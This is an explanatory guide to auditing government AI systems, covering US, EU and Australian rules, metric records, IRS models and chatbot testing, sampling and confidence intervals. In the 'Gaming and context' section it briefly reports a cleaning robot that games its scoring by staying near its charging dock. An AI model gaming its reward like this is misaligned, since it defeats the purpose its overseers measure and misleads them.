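# Auditing government AI systems: metrics that auditors can verify and agencies can show they use

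## What an audit of a government AI system is and what the rules ask agencies to show

Public agencies use artificial intelligence (AI) to choose tax returns for examination, screen applications for benefits, estimate the risk that an offender will reoffend and answer questions from the public. In an audit of such a system, someone who did not build it makes a structured judgement of whether evidence supports what the agency states about it. The word is generally used more loosely. The German Marshall Fund's think-tank paper *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability* notes that laws and policies use "audit" for both an organisation's assessment of itself and a rigorous review by independent people with access to the data.

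A welfare agency might receive 100,000 applications for housing benefit a year and be able to investigate only a few thousand of them. A model trained on past investigations scores each application for the likelihood of fraud or error, and the agency sends the highest-scoring ones to investigators. Those applicants may have to wait longer for their money, hand over bank statements or receive a visit at home.

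An auditor at this agency can begin with project management rather than mathematics. In *Auditing Machine Learning Algorithms*, Jan Roar Beckstrom, chief data scientist at the Norwegian audit office's innovation lab, compares the work to auditing any other project. The auditor can ask whether the agency had a clear goal when it brought the model in and who will maintain it once the consultants leave. It is harder to establish whether the model was trained on skewed data. If investigators spent earlier years visiting one district, they found their fraud there, and the model's scores will reflect where they looked as much as who cheated. The auditor can also check how many honest applicants the model flags, and whether that number differs between citizens and foreigners. Other checks are whether the score remains reliable when the agency redesigns its form or applicants discover which answers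 lower it, whether investigators ever set a score aside, and whether the model now running is the one that was tested.

The UK National Audit Office's *How to audit artificial intelligence models* argues for asking about more than accuracy because developers often optimise a few numerical performance measures and neglect legal compliance, transparency and fairness. In the housing-benefit case, a developer could raise the number of frauds found per hundred investigations without ever considering the people whose investigations found no fraud.

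### Claims, metrics and evidence

Auditors need a *claim*, meaning a statement that a named system will behave acceptably under stated conditions. An agency will probably first say that its model is accurate, fair and secure, which is too vague to check. An example of a claim is "Version 2.3 of the model, applied to new housing-benefit applications in 2026, seldom flags honest applicants", though "seldom" should be replaced with a number.

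A *metric* measures one property of the system, using a fixed formula and a fixed source of data. For this claim, the natural choice is the false positive rate, the share of honest applicants whom the model flags. The *acceptance criterion* is the value the metric must meet, for example 3% or less. *Evidence* is whatever lets another person confirm the result, such as the test data, the program that ran the test, the log of which version ran, and the notes of the officials who decided which applicants were honest.

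Suppose the agency now draws 2,000 applications, investigates every one, and finds 1,840 honest applicants, of whom the model had flagged 46:

false positive rate = 46 ÷ 1,840 = 2.5%

That is a test, and its result is below 3%. An audit judges whether the result is enough to support the claim, and it might not be. The 2,000 applications may have come from files that investigators had opened in earlier years because something looked suspicious. The sample would then leave out most ordinary applicants, and the 2.5% would describe the wrong population. The agency may have replaced version 2.3 since the test. Or the 3% criterion may be too generous. If 92% of all applicants are honest, as in the sample, it allows the agency to investigate 2,760 honest households a year. In any of these cases, an auditor could conclude that the agency has not shown what it set out to show, even though the 2.5%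 was calculated correctly.

An agency can make this judgement easy or impossible before an audit begins. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) defines "auditability" as the properties of a system, and of the organisation around it, that let others evaluate it: traceable data, accessible logs, and documents on how the developers built and tested it. The paper distinguishes auditability from transparency (information about the system is available) and explainability (people can understand how it reaches its outputs). An agency that publishes its source code but kept no record of its tests has been transparent, but an auditor still could not reconstruct the 2.5%.

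### Who audits and what they can see

A *supreme audit institution* is a country's national audit office, such as the US Government Accountability Office (GAO) or the Netherlands Court of Audit. It reports to the legislature and is separate from the departments it examines. An *inspector general* is an independent watchdog inside a US federal agency. A sector inspectorate oversees a single field, such as justice or health, and knows its law and daily practice. Outside auditors include accounting firms, university researchers, journalists and campaigners. Some work under contract, while others have no official standing. The news organisation ProPublica had none when it analysed COMPAS, a score that US courts use to predict reoffending.

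Verma and colleagues observe that internal audits help developers improve a system as they go, but outsiders don't see them as credible, partly because organisations rarely share the results. External auditors are more credible, but if they come in after deployment, the harm may have spread before anyone fixes the fault. They also need someone to give them access. *Algorithmic audit*, a paper from the DRCF, the forum of the UK's digital regulators, suggests that regulators could approve external auditors and help secure their right to sufficient access.

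Access comes in three forms, and each answers different questions about the housing-benefit model.

With *black-box access*, the auditor can send inputs and see outputs but cannot look inside the system. The auditor can submit the same application twice, changing only the postcode, to see whether the score changes. This test does not show why the score changed, or whether the copy under test is the one the investigators use.

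*White-box access* lets the auditor examine the system's code, the numerical parameters that the model has learned and, ideally, the training data. The auditor can then list every input, check whether any of them stands in for nationality, and retrain the model to try to reproduce the agency's figures. The auditor cannot tell from these checks whether investigators follow the scores.

*Access to documents and development records* covers design papers, contracts, test reports and change logs. An auditor could learn only from these records that the developers tried a fairer version and dropped it, or who set the score at which an investigation starts. Records also show whether developers used the same data to build a model and to check it, a fault that Beckstrom describes. The reported performance is then almost certainly too high, because the model was tested on cases it had already learned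 from. An auditor who tests the model on new cases might notice that it performs worse than reported, but the records would show why. However, records contain only what somebody chose to write down.

### What US agencies must do: memorandum M-25-21

In the United States, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that sets management rules for the executive branch, issued the governing text on AI for federal agencies. In *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (M-25-21), dated 3 April 2025, OMB director Russell Vought (2025) told agencies to adopt AI faster and to control its risks.

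The strict part applies only to *high-impact AI*, meaning systems whose output is a principal basis for decisions or actions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety. Some listed uses are presumed to be high-impact, including detecting fraud against government services. Having a human in the loop does not by itself take a system off the list. The housing-benefit model would therefore count as high-impact if a federal agency ran it, unless an official argued in writing that its score was not a principal basis for any action. That argument would be hard to defend where the score determines whom the agency investigates.

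The memorandum has three limits that matter to an auditor. It does not bind the states, which run many American benefit programmes. Its risk practices do not apply to the intelligence agencies. Its definition of AI excludes systems that follow only rules written by people, so it does not cover a hand-made checklist that sends every applicant with two addresses to an investigator, even though applicants would notice no difference if an AI system did the same.

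For high-impact AI, Vought requires seven minimum practices. The last column of the table applies each to the housing-benefit model.

| Practice | What the agency must do | What an auditor could ask to see |
|---|---|---|
| Testing before deployment | Develop tests and risk plans that reflect expected real-world outcomes | Results on applications that the model had never seen |
| AI impact assessment | Document purpose, expected benefit, data quality, effects on privacy and civil rights, costs, reassessment dates and independent review; an official signs to accept the risk | The signed assessment, with the reviewer's comments |
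| Ongoing monitoring | Test and periodically review the system, where feasible, for harm and for changes in the system, its data or its use | Monthly figures since launch, and what staff did after a bad month |
| Training of operators | Give sufficient, periodic training specific to the system | Whether investigators can explain what a score means |
| Human oversight | Ensure suitable oversight and accountability, with a fail-safe when practicable | Cases in which staff overruled a score, and who can switch the model off |
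| Remedies and appeals | Offer timely human review and a chance to appeal, when appropriate | The number of appeals, their duration and their outcomes |
| Public feedback | Give users and the public a way to comment, where appropriate, and use what they say | Comments received and the changes that followed |

None of the seven sets a performance threshold, such as a maximum false positive rate, a maximum gap between groups or a minimum number of test cases. Agencies must have a plan to stop using high-impact AI that does not perform "at an appropriate level", but each agency decides what level is appropriate. Metrics are also optional in places, since an agency may support a system's expected benefit with "specific metrics or qualitative analysis".

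There is a fair case for leaving numerical thresholds out of M-25-21, since it covers medical devices, legally binding translation and parole decisions, and no single error rate would make sense for all of them. But this means the agency that wants to use a model also decides how good the model has to be. An auditor can still ask whether the agency wrote down a threshold before it ran the test, and why it chose that value.

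Agencies often buy models they cannot inspect. Vought requires them to test these models by other means, such as querying the service and observing the outputs, or giving evaluation data to the vendor and obtaining the results. The second method provides much weaker evidence because the vendor runs the test and the agency cannot easily confirm which version produced the results. The memorandum also encourages agencies to check that vendors have not trained their systems on known test data, which is harder to establish once the vendor has a copy.

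The independent reviewer must work within the agency and must not have taken part in developing the system. The reviewer examines the impact assessment, so they could do the job from the paperwork without running the model. Any comments go into the file and to the official who accepts the risk, who is not obliged to act on them. The review is still an audit in the basic sense, because someone other than the builder weighs the evidence, but the reviewer and the official answer to the same agency head.

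Agencies had 365 days, until 3 April 2026, to document that they had put the practices in place for their high-impact uses. An agency must safely discontinue a use that does not comply, but there are two ways to keep it running without full compliance. One is a *waiver*, which lets an agency's chief AI officer set aside one or more requirements for a particular system. The officer must first find in writing that compliance would make people's safety or rights less secure overall, or would unacceptably hamper the agency's critical work. The officer cannot delegate the decision, must recertify the waiver every year and must report it to OMB within 30 days. The agency must also publish a summary of the waiver with its justification, so far as law and policy allow.

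The other is the exemption for *pilots*. A trial is exempt from the minimum practices if it is limited in scale and duration, the chief AI officer certifies it and the agency tracks the certification centrally, people can opt in and out when possible, and the agency applies the practices where practicable. M-25-21 sets no maximum number of applicants or months for a pilot, and it requires agencies to publish summaries of waivers but not of pilot certifications. These gaps make pilots worth examining early in an audit, since a fraud model that has scored applications for two years under a pilot certification affects people just as a full deployment would.

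### What GAO found missing

GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (March 2026) examined how well OMB's guidance deals with privacy. GAO convened twelve experts, who named thirteen difficulties in protecting privacy when organisations use AI. GAO picked the ten that OMB could reasonably address and compared each with M-25-21 and related guidance. It judged that OMB had fully addressed two (the shortage of skilled federal staff and the difficulty of running privacy protections at scale) and partially addressed the other eight.

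One of the eight is directly about auditing. Testing whether the housing-benefit model treats disabled applicants fairly requires knowing which applicants are disabled, and a test file with that information puts the people in it at risk. OMB requires agencies to test their models, by querying the service if they cannot inspect the model. GAO found no specific guidance on how to keep sensitive data from being exposed while agencies evaluate and audit their models. It also found no performance measures for privacy risks, which agencies could have used to assess their systems or write contract terms. GAO recommended that OMB close these gaps by issuing new guidance or helping agencies share what they know. OMB did not comment on GAO's draft.

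GAO based its score of two out of ten on documents, not on agencies' behaviour. A topic could earn full marks on fairly soft wording. Staffing, for example, passed largely because OMB encourages agencies to recruit and train people. A careful agency may have good answers of its own on all ten topics, but it would have found little in the guidance to help with auditing.

### How the European and Australian rules compare

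Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act sets similar legal requirements. High-risk systems must achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity and perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. Here too, the rule gives no number for "appropriate", but it does require the provider, usually the maker, to declare the system's accuracy levels and the metrics behind them in the instructions for use. This gives auditors a specific figure to test, which M-25-21 does not guarantee.

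These duties do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved the start date from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include assessing eligibility for public benefits. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* confirms the new date. The main reasons the legislators gave were the late arrival of technical standards and the slow creation of national supervisory authorities. Systems already in service by December 2027 fall under the rules only if their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A benefit model that a ministry starts using today and does not significantly change could therefore run for more than three years before it has to comply.

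The European Union's amending regulation also extends a legal basis for processing sensitive personal data to bodies that only use a high-risk system. They may process the data to detect and correct bias, but only exceptionally and under strict safeguards. This addresses one part of the problem that GAO raised, which is whether an agency may use the data at all. The regulation notes that biometric systems are currently the only Annex III uses that require an outside assessment body, so the maker of a benefit model would assess its own conformity.

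Australia's standard is more detailed but less binding. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Australian Government AI technical standard* (2025) covers AI systems from design to retirement. The law firm Dundas Lawyers counts 42 statements and 148 criteria in it, some "required" and the rest "recommended". One required criterion, in the standard's *Statement 4*, is end-to-end auditability. The explanatory notes suggest this could include logging the version number and each modification to the system, with who made it, on what authority and why. An auditor checking which version is in use would start with that log. *Statement 26* adds that testers should document how much real-world testing they did and determine whether the results are statistically significant, which M-25-21 does not address. IDM's trade-press report *Australian Agencies Get AI Governance Framework* describes agencies as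 "encouraged" to apply the standard, so a "required" criterion is a condition for meeting the standard, not in itself a legal duty.

### Where the practice came from

Public auditors wrote down how to examine such systems several years before most of these rules existed. A court in The Hague had ruled that SyRI, the Dutch government's fraud detection system, breached European law. According to the INTOSAI Journal's *Developing an Audit Framework for Algorithms*, public and parliamentary debate about algorithms intensified after the ruling, and auditors had few guidelines to work from.

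The audit offices of Finland, Germany, the Netherlands, Norway and the United Kingdom issued a joint white paper on auditing machine learning, dated 24 November 2020 in the AI Standards Hub's *Auditing machine learning algorithms* (2020). *White Paper on Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence*, by the Bundesrechnungshof, Germany's federal audit office, calls it the first internationally agreed paper of its kind. The joint paper drew on pilot audits and long experience with ordinary software projects, and its core is a catalogue of questions and methods. Auditors first review the documentation. Those with enough technical knowledge can then try to reproduce the model from its records, and can train alternatives on the same data to see whether the agency's choice was sensible.

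GAO followed with its own framework in June 2021. *Artificial Intelligence* (2021) groups its practices under four principles: governance, data, performance and monitoring. Each practice comes with questions for agencies and auditors and procedures for the auditor to carry out. The data principle, for example, already separates testing from auditing. The agency runs security and privacy assessments, and the auditor reviews them to judge whether they identify deficiencies and how promptly staff correct those deficiencies.

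Auditors differ in emphasis on how new a skill this is. The INTOSAI Journal's *The Use of Artificial Intelligence Techniques in Auditing* reports Beckstrom's view that AI is an IT system, not magic, and that auditors already know how to audit IT systems. The National Audit Office puts more emphasis on the difference, because a machine-learning model derives its own rules from data and those rules can be hard to understand or interrogate. Both views seem right about different parts of auditing the housing-benefit model. Any competent auditor can check the contract and the change log, but finding out whether the model has learned a stand-in for nationality takes someone who can read code and handle data.

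Riksrevisjonen's *Framework for the assessment of responsible AI*, from the Norwegian audit office, records that the five offices updated the white paper in 2023. It also points to a separate Dutch framework from 2021, which covers simpler systems as well as machine learning. The Netherlands Court of Audit used that framework on nine government algorithms in 2022. The five offices have now worked with Brazil's to produce a new catalogue and helper tool, which the National Audit Office describes as a playbook covering topics from governance and data to change control and live operation. Australia's Digital Transformation Agency has issued an addendum on agentic AI, meaning systems that carry out tasks with some independence.

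Governments have moved less evenly. In March 2026, twelve audit offices published a joint audit, coordinated by SAI Israel (2026), of how ready their governments were for AI. *2026 Parallel Audit on AI* (2026), the consolidated report from EUROSAI, the European association of audit offices, shows that all the countries reported having an oversight body but only about half had published guidelines. The auditors concluded that ethics often remained a commitment to principles without "consistent, testable assurance".

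## How to write a metric that an auditor can check

A benefits agency's policy might promise to "select applications for investigation fairly and accurately". Before an auditor can test that promise, the agency has to specify which decision should be accurate, for which applications, and who determines what the right answer was.

Nobody can choose a sensible metric for an AI system until somebody has stated what the system is for, and some agencies have not written that down. GAO reviewed the 126 AI uses that the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax agency, listed in its internal inventory in June 2025. More than a quarter of the entries did not explain how the use would benefit the agency.

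Suppose our benefits agency does know what it wants. It screens 20,000 applications a month, and its model flags the 1,000 with the highest scores for investigation. An application counts as incorrect if it would have led to an overpayment, whether through fraud or an honest mistake. "Accurately" could then mean that most flagged applications are incorrect, that the model misses few incorrect applications, or that it flags few correct ones. Checking whether the model works "fairly" requires comparing the same measures between groups of applicants.

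### The metric record

A *metric record* is the written specification of a metric. The agency might start with precision, the share of flags that turn out to be right, and fill in the record like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Decision measured | The model's monthly choice of 1,000 applications, before staff remove any |
| Population | All new applications received in the month, including those that applicants later withdraw |
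| Formula | Flagged applications found incorrect ÷ all flagged applications |
| Source of the true answer | An investigator's finding, from bank statements and payslips, of an overpayment above $50 a month |
| Acceptance criterion | At least 25% |
| Test schedule | Every month, counted 90 days after the model flags the applications |
| Owner | The head of investigations, by name |
| Stored evidence | Flags and scores, the model's version number, investigators' findings, and the program that calculates the figure |
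| Action on failure | After one month below 25%, a written explanation within 30 days; after two in a row, staff stop using the flags |

The *decision* comes first because a figure can describe the wrong decision. If staff review the flags and drop those that look harmless, precision among the remaining cases depends on the staff as well as the model. An auditor might credit the model with the staff's good judgement.

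The *population* and the *formula* need to be defined just as carefully. Suppose investigators find that 300 of the 1,000 flagged applications are incorrect, and another 100 flagged applicants withdraw when the investigation letter arrives. Precision is 300 ÷ 1,000 = 30% if the agency includes the withdrawals in the total and 300 ÷ 900 = 33% if it excludes them. Either choice may be defensible, but an agency that can switch between them can raise its reported precision without changing the model.

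The *source of the true answer* is easy to overlook because investigators' findings look like facts once they are in a database. If the agency lowered the overpayment threshold from $50 to $1, more applications would count as incorrect and precision would rise. If the agency records the threshold, an auditor can check some closed files to see whether the investigators applied it.

Auditors who follow GAO's 2021 *Artificial Intelligence Accountability Framework* ask what justifies each metric and whether it fits the system's goals. The *acceptance criterion* needs a justification too. If the criterion is 25%, the agency investigates three correct applicants for every incorrect one, and it should be able to explain why that is tolerable. It also has to set the criterion before it sees the results, or it could choose a number that the model has already reached.

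The right *schedule* depends on how quickly the thing being detected changes. GAO contrasts software that recognises images of an object, whose appearance changes slowly, with software that detects phishing, where attackers change their tactics to avoid detection. Benefit fraud is closer to phishing, so an annual test would probably be too infrequent. The 90-day wait gives slow investigations time to finish.

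When a metric names an *owner*, the auditor knows whom to interview and who has the authority to act. With the *stored evidence*, the auditor can recalculate the figure. Agencies can fall short on documentation even when their work is sound. FedScoop's *IRS dinged by GAO for subpar documentation of AI audit models* describes a pilot in which the IRS used AI to select returns for its National Research Program, whose examinations measure how well taxpayers comply. The agency had not finished documenting several elements of the selection models. GAO warned that the IRS could struggle to retain what its staff knew and to apply the models consistently.

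The *action on failure* shows whether the metric has any consequences. GAO expects monitoring plans to include corrective actions, and expects agencies to document each deficiency, what they did about it and how this affected the output. An auditor can look for a month when precision was below 25% and check for the written explanation. If precision has been below 25% for half a year and staff still use the flags, the agency isn't using the metric to control the model.

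### What the agency can and cannot know

After 90 days, the investigators have checked all 1,000 flagged applications and found 300 incorrect and 700 correct. Nobody has investigated the other 19,000. The table compares the model's flags with the true outcomes. The figures in brackets are estimates that the agency can obtain only by doing more work.

| | Incorrect | Correct | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
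| Flagged | 300 | 700 | 1,000 |
| Not flagged | unknown (about 380) | unknown (about 18,620) | 19,000 |
| Total | unknown (about 680) | unknown (about 19,320) | 20,000 |

Three metrics come from this table:

precision = flagged and incorrect ÷ all flagged = 300 ÷ 1,000 = 30%

recall = flagged and incorrect ÷ all incorrect = 300 ÷ (300 + missed)

false positive rate = flagged and correct ÷ all correct = 700 ÷ (700 + correct and not flagged)

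Precision needs only the top row, so the agency can calculate it, and the model passes. Recall and the false positive rate also depend on applications that no one has examined. If the model missed nothing, recall is 100% and the false positive rate is 700 ÷ 19,700 = 3.6%. If one in ten of the unflagged applications is incorrect, the model missed 1,900. Recall then falls to 300 ÷ 2,200 = 14%, while the false positive rate rises only to 700 ÷ 17,800 = 3.9%. As long as incorrect applications are fairly rare, an auditor can reasonably estimate the false positive rate without further evidence, but not recall.

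The agency can fix this by investigating a random sample of the applications that the model did not flag. If it draws 500 of the 19,000, investigates them in the same way as the flagged ones, and finds 10 incorrect, that is 2%, or about 380 of the 19,000. Recall is then about 300 ÷ 680 = 44%, so the model misses more than half of the incorrect applications. This estimate is rough because it rests on only ten cases, but without the sample the agency would have no estimate of recall.

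Staff must not choose the 500 files. Picking files that look odd would overstate how much the model misses, and picking thin files that are quick to close would probably understate it. Ideally, investigators would also not know which files came from the sample, since they may look harder at an application that a model has flagged.

Investigating the sample burdens about 490 people out of 500 who have done nothing wrong and were not under suspicion, and it takes investigators' time away from flagged cases. The agency can reduce the burden by spreading the sample over several months. The results help the agency judge whether the model is worth having. About 3.4% of all applications are incorrect (680 of 20,000), so investigating 1,000 chosen at random would find about 34 incorrect ones. Investigating the 1,000 applications the model flagged found 300, almost nine times as many.

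The IRS has faced this problem with large partnerships, businesses that pass their profits on to partners who then pay the tax. GAO's *Tax Enforcement* (2023) found that the IRS had developed the statistical models that help it review partnership returns without representative samples of returns and with untested assumptions. GAO recommended representative sampling that included returns the models had not identified as risky. In September 2024, IRS officials reported that subject matter experts were reviewing a sample, and GAO closed the recommendation as implemented. An expert's review of a return costs much less than a full examination, but it is presumably also less accurate, since an expert who only reads the return may miss what an examiner would find in the books.

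### Proxy measures at the IRS

When an agency cannot measure what it cares about, or cannot yet, it uses a *proxy*, a measurable quantity that it hopes will change with it. The IRS wants to examine the returns of taxpayers who underpay. Its main proxy is the no-change rate, the percentage of examinations that end without a change to the return. In the benefits example, 700 of the 1,000 investigations found nothing, so the equivalent rate is 70%, or 100% minus precision.

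The Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA), which audits the IRS, looked at this proxy in *The IRS Could Leverage Examination Results in Artificial Intelligence Examination Case Selection* (2025). The audit covered models that help the IRS choose which individual, corporate and large partnership returns to examine, or which issues to examine in them. TIGTA noted that a high percentage of past examinations had ended with no change, including nearly 50% of those selected by one older method for corporate returns.

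Like precision, the no-change rate leaves out the returns that the IRS never opened. It also mixes how well the IRS selects returns with how hard they are to examine. Large partnerships can have many tiers and thousands of partners, and TIGTA attributes the high rate partly to the difficulty of tracing transactions through them. A no-change result may therefore mean that the partnership paid what it owed, or that the examiner could not find the partner who underpaid.

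Timing also distorts the no-change rate. IRS management told TIGTA that examinations without a change tend to close sooner, so early figures run high. For example, by April 2024 the IRS had selected 82 large partnership returns that its model rated high-risk. TIGTA published a follow-up in March 2026. According to the Journal of Accountancy, 36 of the examinations had closed as of December 2025, 92% of them with no change. That looks no better than the past average, which GAO put at more than 80% for tax years 2010 to 2018. But if the 46 unfinished examinations all led to a change, the final rate would be about 40%, and if none did, it would be about 96%. The 92% is a reason for concern, but it is too early to conclude that the model has failed.

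Proxies can also conflict. In a pilot of a model for selecting individual returns, the IRS found that the model would bring in more tax per hour of examination but would also produce more examinations with no change, putting more compliant taxpayers through an examination for nothing. Management had not decided whether to deploy it. A metric record written before the pilot would have stated which result mattered more, or how many extra fruitless examinations the additional tax was worth.

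TIGTA's main criticism was that the IRS did not always feed examination results back into its models. The models were "unsupervised", meaning they learned from current returns without labels showing which ones were wrong. The model for individual returns estimates what each line should contain and gives a higher score to lines that differ more from the estimate. The score therefore measures how unusual a line is, as a proxy for whether it is incorrect, and only examinations can show how often unusual lines are incorrect.

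Old examinations reflect where the IRS chose to look, which is a reasonable argument against training a model on them but doesn't justify leaving the results out when the IRS measures the model. Much of the data for this measurement already existed. The model suggests up to three issues to examine in each return, examiners may drop them or add their own, and the closing report lists every adjustment by issue. TIGTA proposed comparing these records to find suggestions that repeatedly led to no adjustment, and productive issues that examiners had added but the model had missed.

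Examination results arrive late. For 2021 returns, the first examinations began in October 2022 and the model made its last run in February 2023, so most results could only have helped a later year's version. The IRS had properly tested some models before deployment, including a controlled trial that compared the model that picks issues on individual returns with the staff who used to do the job by hand. But it lacked a sufficient process for checking whether models in use did better than the earlier methods. For the corporate model, which replaced the older method for selecting certain returns in 2021, the responsible division had no specific data on examination results. The IRS agreed to establish procedures for documenting measurement plans, subject to staffing and new Treasury guidance.

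### A chat service with statistics but no measure of accuracy

The IRS's collection function, which deals with unpaid tax and missing returns, runs a chatbot that can transfer people to staff. TIGTA's *Opportunities Exist to Improve the Quality of Chat Applications* (June 2026) found that the IRS had not assessed the service's accuracy or effectiveness and had no performance measures for it. The agency nevertheless made the staffed part permanent in June 2025. The chatbot gives preprogrammed answers and does not use generative AI, so it may not count as AI under M-25-21, but an agency would need the same kind of metric for a more advanced chatbot.

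The IRS chat service produced statistics on waiting times, the length of chats and how many chats each employee handled at once. One report showed an employee handling 603 chats at once, although the system allowed only three. IRS technicians thought employees might be leaving finished chats open, which would distort the calculation. The reports for 2023 and 2024 contained 635,684 codes for how a chat had ended but only 613,056 chats. Managers knew the totals did not match but had not investigated why.

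Without a fixed population, the same data can give different resolution rates. TIGTA counted 290,181 of 635,684 chats as resolved, or 46%. Its total included 136,838 chats that taxpayers had abandoned before reaching anyone. The IRS excludes those chats, which raises the rate to 58%. Neither percentage is the share of people who received a correct answer, because the code for a resolved chat also covers people whom staff referred to another part of the IRS. The chatbot asked some users whether its information had been helpful, but officials told the auditors that they neither collected nor reviewed the responses.

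TIGTA then tried the chatbot itself, which the IRS had not done. It followed 206 paths through the menus and found that 29 of them (14%) had responses that could be improved, such as broken links. It also typed 53 terms into the search box. For 44 of them (83%), the chatbot did not recognise the term or gave an insufficient response, and some entries returned programming code. The IRS has since reported that it corrected the broken links and insufficient responses. The test would become a proper accuracy metric if the IRS drew the terms at random from what taxpayers type, wrote down the right answer to each in advance, and repeated the test whenever the chatbot or the tax rules changed.

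### What existing guidance offers

Agencies can use existing definitions and ranges from the GovAI Coalition, whose members come from government, civil society and industry. Its *Guide to Measuring AI Performance* (2024), written for officials who assess AI products before buying them, defines the common metrics and gives a "good range" for many of them. The range for accuracy, the share of all cases that a system gets right, is 85% to 100%. For precision and recall it is 70% to 100%.

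These ranges would mislead our benefits agency. Its model sorts 18,920 of 20,000 applications correctly, an accuracy of 94.6%, but a model that flagged nobody would reach 96.6%, because only 680 applications are incorrect. The range for precision is too strict. Even a perfect model that had to flag 1,000 applications would flag 320 correct ones along with the 680 incorrect ones, giving it a precision of 68%, just below "good".

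The GovAI Coalition warns that the ranges depend on context and gives sensible examples. When software counts hikers for safety, missing a person matters much more than mistaking a deer for one, whereas a gunshot detector needs to avoid both kinds of error. The guide is useful as a glossary for questioning vendors, but it does not cover where the true answers come from, who owns a metric or how often to calculate it. An agency could therefore follow it closely and still be unable to reproduce its figures for an auditor.

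Australia's technical standard covers the choice of metrics in more detail. *Statement 12* requires agencies to identify, assess and select metrics appropriate to the system, and warns that relying on a single metric can create false confidence. Agencies must also weigh the consequences of different errors and document the trade-offs. The standard recommends, but does not require, that they keep verifying that the metrics are correct. Such a check would have caught the 603 simultaneous chats. The standard leaves the acceptance values to the agency, which seems right because general ranges fit the benefits example so badly.

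The UK framework, *Evaluation-driven approach to building safe, fair and reliable AI* (2025), comes closest to a full metric record. Mibin Boban of the Government Digital Service wrote it with a working group from several departments. Teams using it document target values at the planning stage, such as precision and recall or the maximum acceptable error rate. They later report results against those targets, recommend whether to go ahead, record who approved the launch, and test again when the model changes. An auditor could follow these records from the target to the decision. However, one of the sample targets is 90% accuracy, which the model that flags nobody would meet. Boban also describes the framework as "not a checklist or a rigid standard", and departments may adapt it. An auditor can therefore ask a department why it left out a step, but cannot treat the omission as a breach.

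### Borrowed metrics: benchmarks for AI agents

A published benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring method. Its population is someone else's tasks, not the agency's own, but agencies considering AI agents may be tempted to rely on it because the formula and the right answers are already in place.

Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Benchmarks Fail Public Sector Requirements*, examined more than 1,300 papers on agent benchmarks. Drawing on research in public administration, they looked for benchmarks that:

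- follow a process made up of connected tasks, where a later step depends on an earlier one
- use realistic tasks and data
- test work that is specific to the public sector
- report both cost and fairness

No benchmark met all of these criteria. About 21% of the papers reported cost and 1.9% reported fairness, while 77.6% reported neither. Only eight benchmarks were both process-based and specific to the public sector, and they dealt with courts, climate finance, logistics and security, not decisions on benefits.

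A language model did most of the reading, so Rystrøm and colleagues labelled 54 papers by hand and compared the results. Agreement was poor on whether a benchmark followed a process, a criterion the model marked as met about three times as often as the human readers did. Agreement was much better on fairness and complete on cost. The main finding probably holds, because only one paper in the collection reported both cost and fairness, so errors on the other criteria could have hidden at most one complete benchmark. The researchers made the criteria deliberately demanding, setting aside whether anyone could feasibly build a benchmark that met them all. The review dates from January 2026, so newer benchmarks may do better.

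A benchmark score can help an agency narrow down a list of products, but it is weak evidence that an agent will handle the agency's own cases. Rystrøm and colleagues advise treating any missing criterion as a limit on what the score can support. The agency still needs a metric record that uses its own applications as the population.

### Gaming and context

A common objection to fixed metrics is that people work towards the number and lose sight of the purpose. Our head of investigations could raise precision by flagging only the 200 applications with the highest scores. If 120 of them were incorrect, precision would double from 30% to 60% without anyone falsifying anything, but recall would fall from 44% to 18%. Similarly, staff at the chat service could have raised the share of resolved chats by referring more people elsewhere. AI systems can do this too. Boban describes a cleaning robot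 that exploits its scoring by staying near its charging dock instead of cleaning the floor.

Metrics also leave out context. The false positive rate counts each of the 700 correct applicants once, whether the investigation delayed a payment by two days or caused someone to lose their flat. The right criterion can also depend on the use. The GovAI Coalition notes that San José wants public communications at an eighth-grade reading level or lower, but at a third-grade level or lower in an emergency.

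The usual reply is that an agency should justify its choice of metric and pair it with others. If the agency reports precision together with recall, estimated from the random sample, an auditor can see recall fall when the agency cuts its flags to 200. Fixing the number of flags at 1,000 in the record would prevent this altogether. Context is harder to capture by adding metrics. The GovAI Coalition recommends mixing quantitative and qualitative measures, which here could mean reading a few dozen complaints a month or interviewing people whose payments were late. Even without a formula, an auditor can check that the agency did this and what it changed as a result.

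Adding metrics also creates a risk, because an agency with ten of them can usually find one that has improved. The record should therefore state which metric takes precedence when two conflict, as they did in the IRS pilot. If the agency concludes that 25% was the wrong criterion, it can set a new one, provided that it keeps the old version and records the date of the change and the reason for it. An auditor can then see whether the change came before or after a month of poor results.

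## How many cases an auditor must check

In the housing-benefit test, the model flagged 46 of 1,840 honest applicants, or 2.5%, which met the 3% criterion. But 2.5% is only an estimate of the true rate, which the agency would find by investigating every applicant. If the true rate were 3.1%, a random sample of this size would still show 46 or fewer flags about one time in thirteen, and the agency would approve a model that fails the criterion.

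A *confidence interval* shows how far the estimate could plausibly be from the truth. For a share p measured on n random cases, the usual approximation to the 95% interval is:

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) ÷ n)

Here the 95% confidence interval is 2.5% plus or minus 0.7 percentage points, or about 1.8% to 3.2%. The 95% means that if auditors drew many samples and calculated an interval from each, about 95 in 100 of those intervals would contain the true rate. With fewer than about ten failures, the approximation is poor and auditors should use an exact method. Since n is under a square root, halving the interval's width takes four times as many cases. If the measured rate stayed at 2.5%, the agency would need about 3,750 honest applicants instead of 1,840 to bring the upper end down to 3%.

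The benefits agency's estimate of 44% recall is too imprecise to pin down the model's performance. With 10 incorrect applications found among 500 unflagged ones, the exact confidence interval for the error rate runs from about 1% to 3.6%, so the model's recall could be anywhere from 30% to 60%.

A figure needs a confidence interval if the agency uses it to describe cases beyond those it checked. The agency investigated all 1,000 applications that its model flagged in one month, so a precision of 30% is exact for that month. As a guide to later months, it is an estimate with an interval of about 27% to 33%. *New Report*, a February 2026 summary from NIST, the US standards institute, makes the same distinction for AI benchmarks. Accuracy on the benchmark's own questions has a narrower interval than accuracy on all similar questions, so some pairs of language models differ significantly in the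 former but not in the latter. ExecutiveGov reports that a draft NIST guide recommends that evaluators publish confidence intervals or standard errors with their results.

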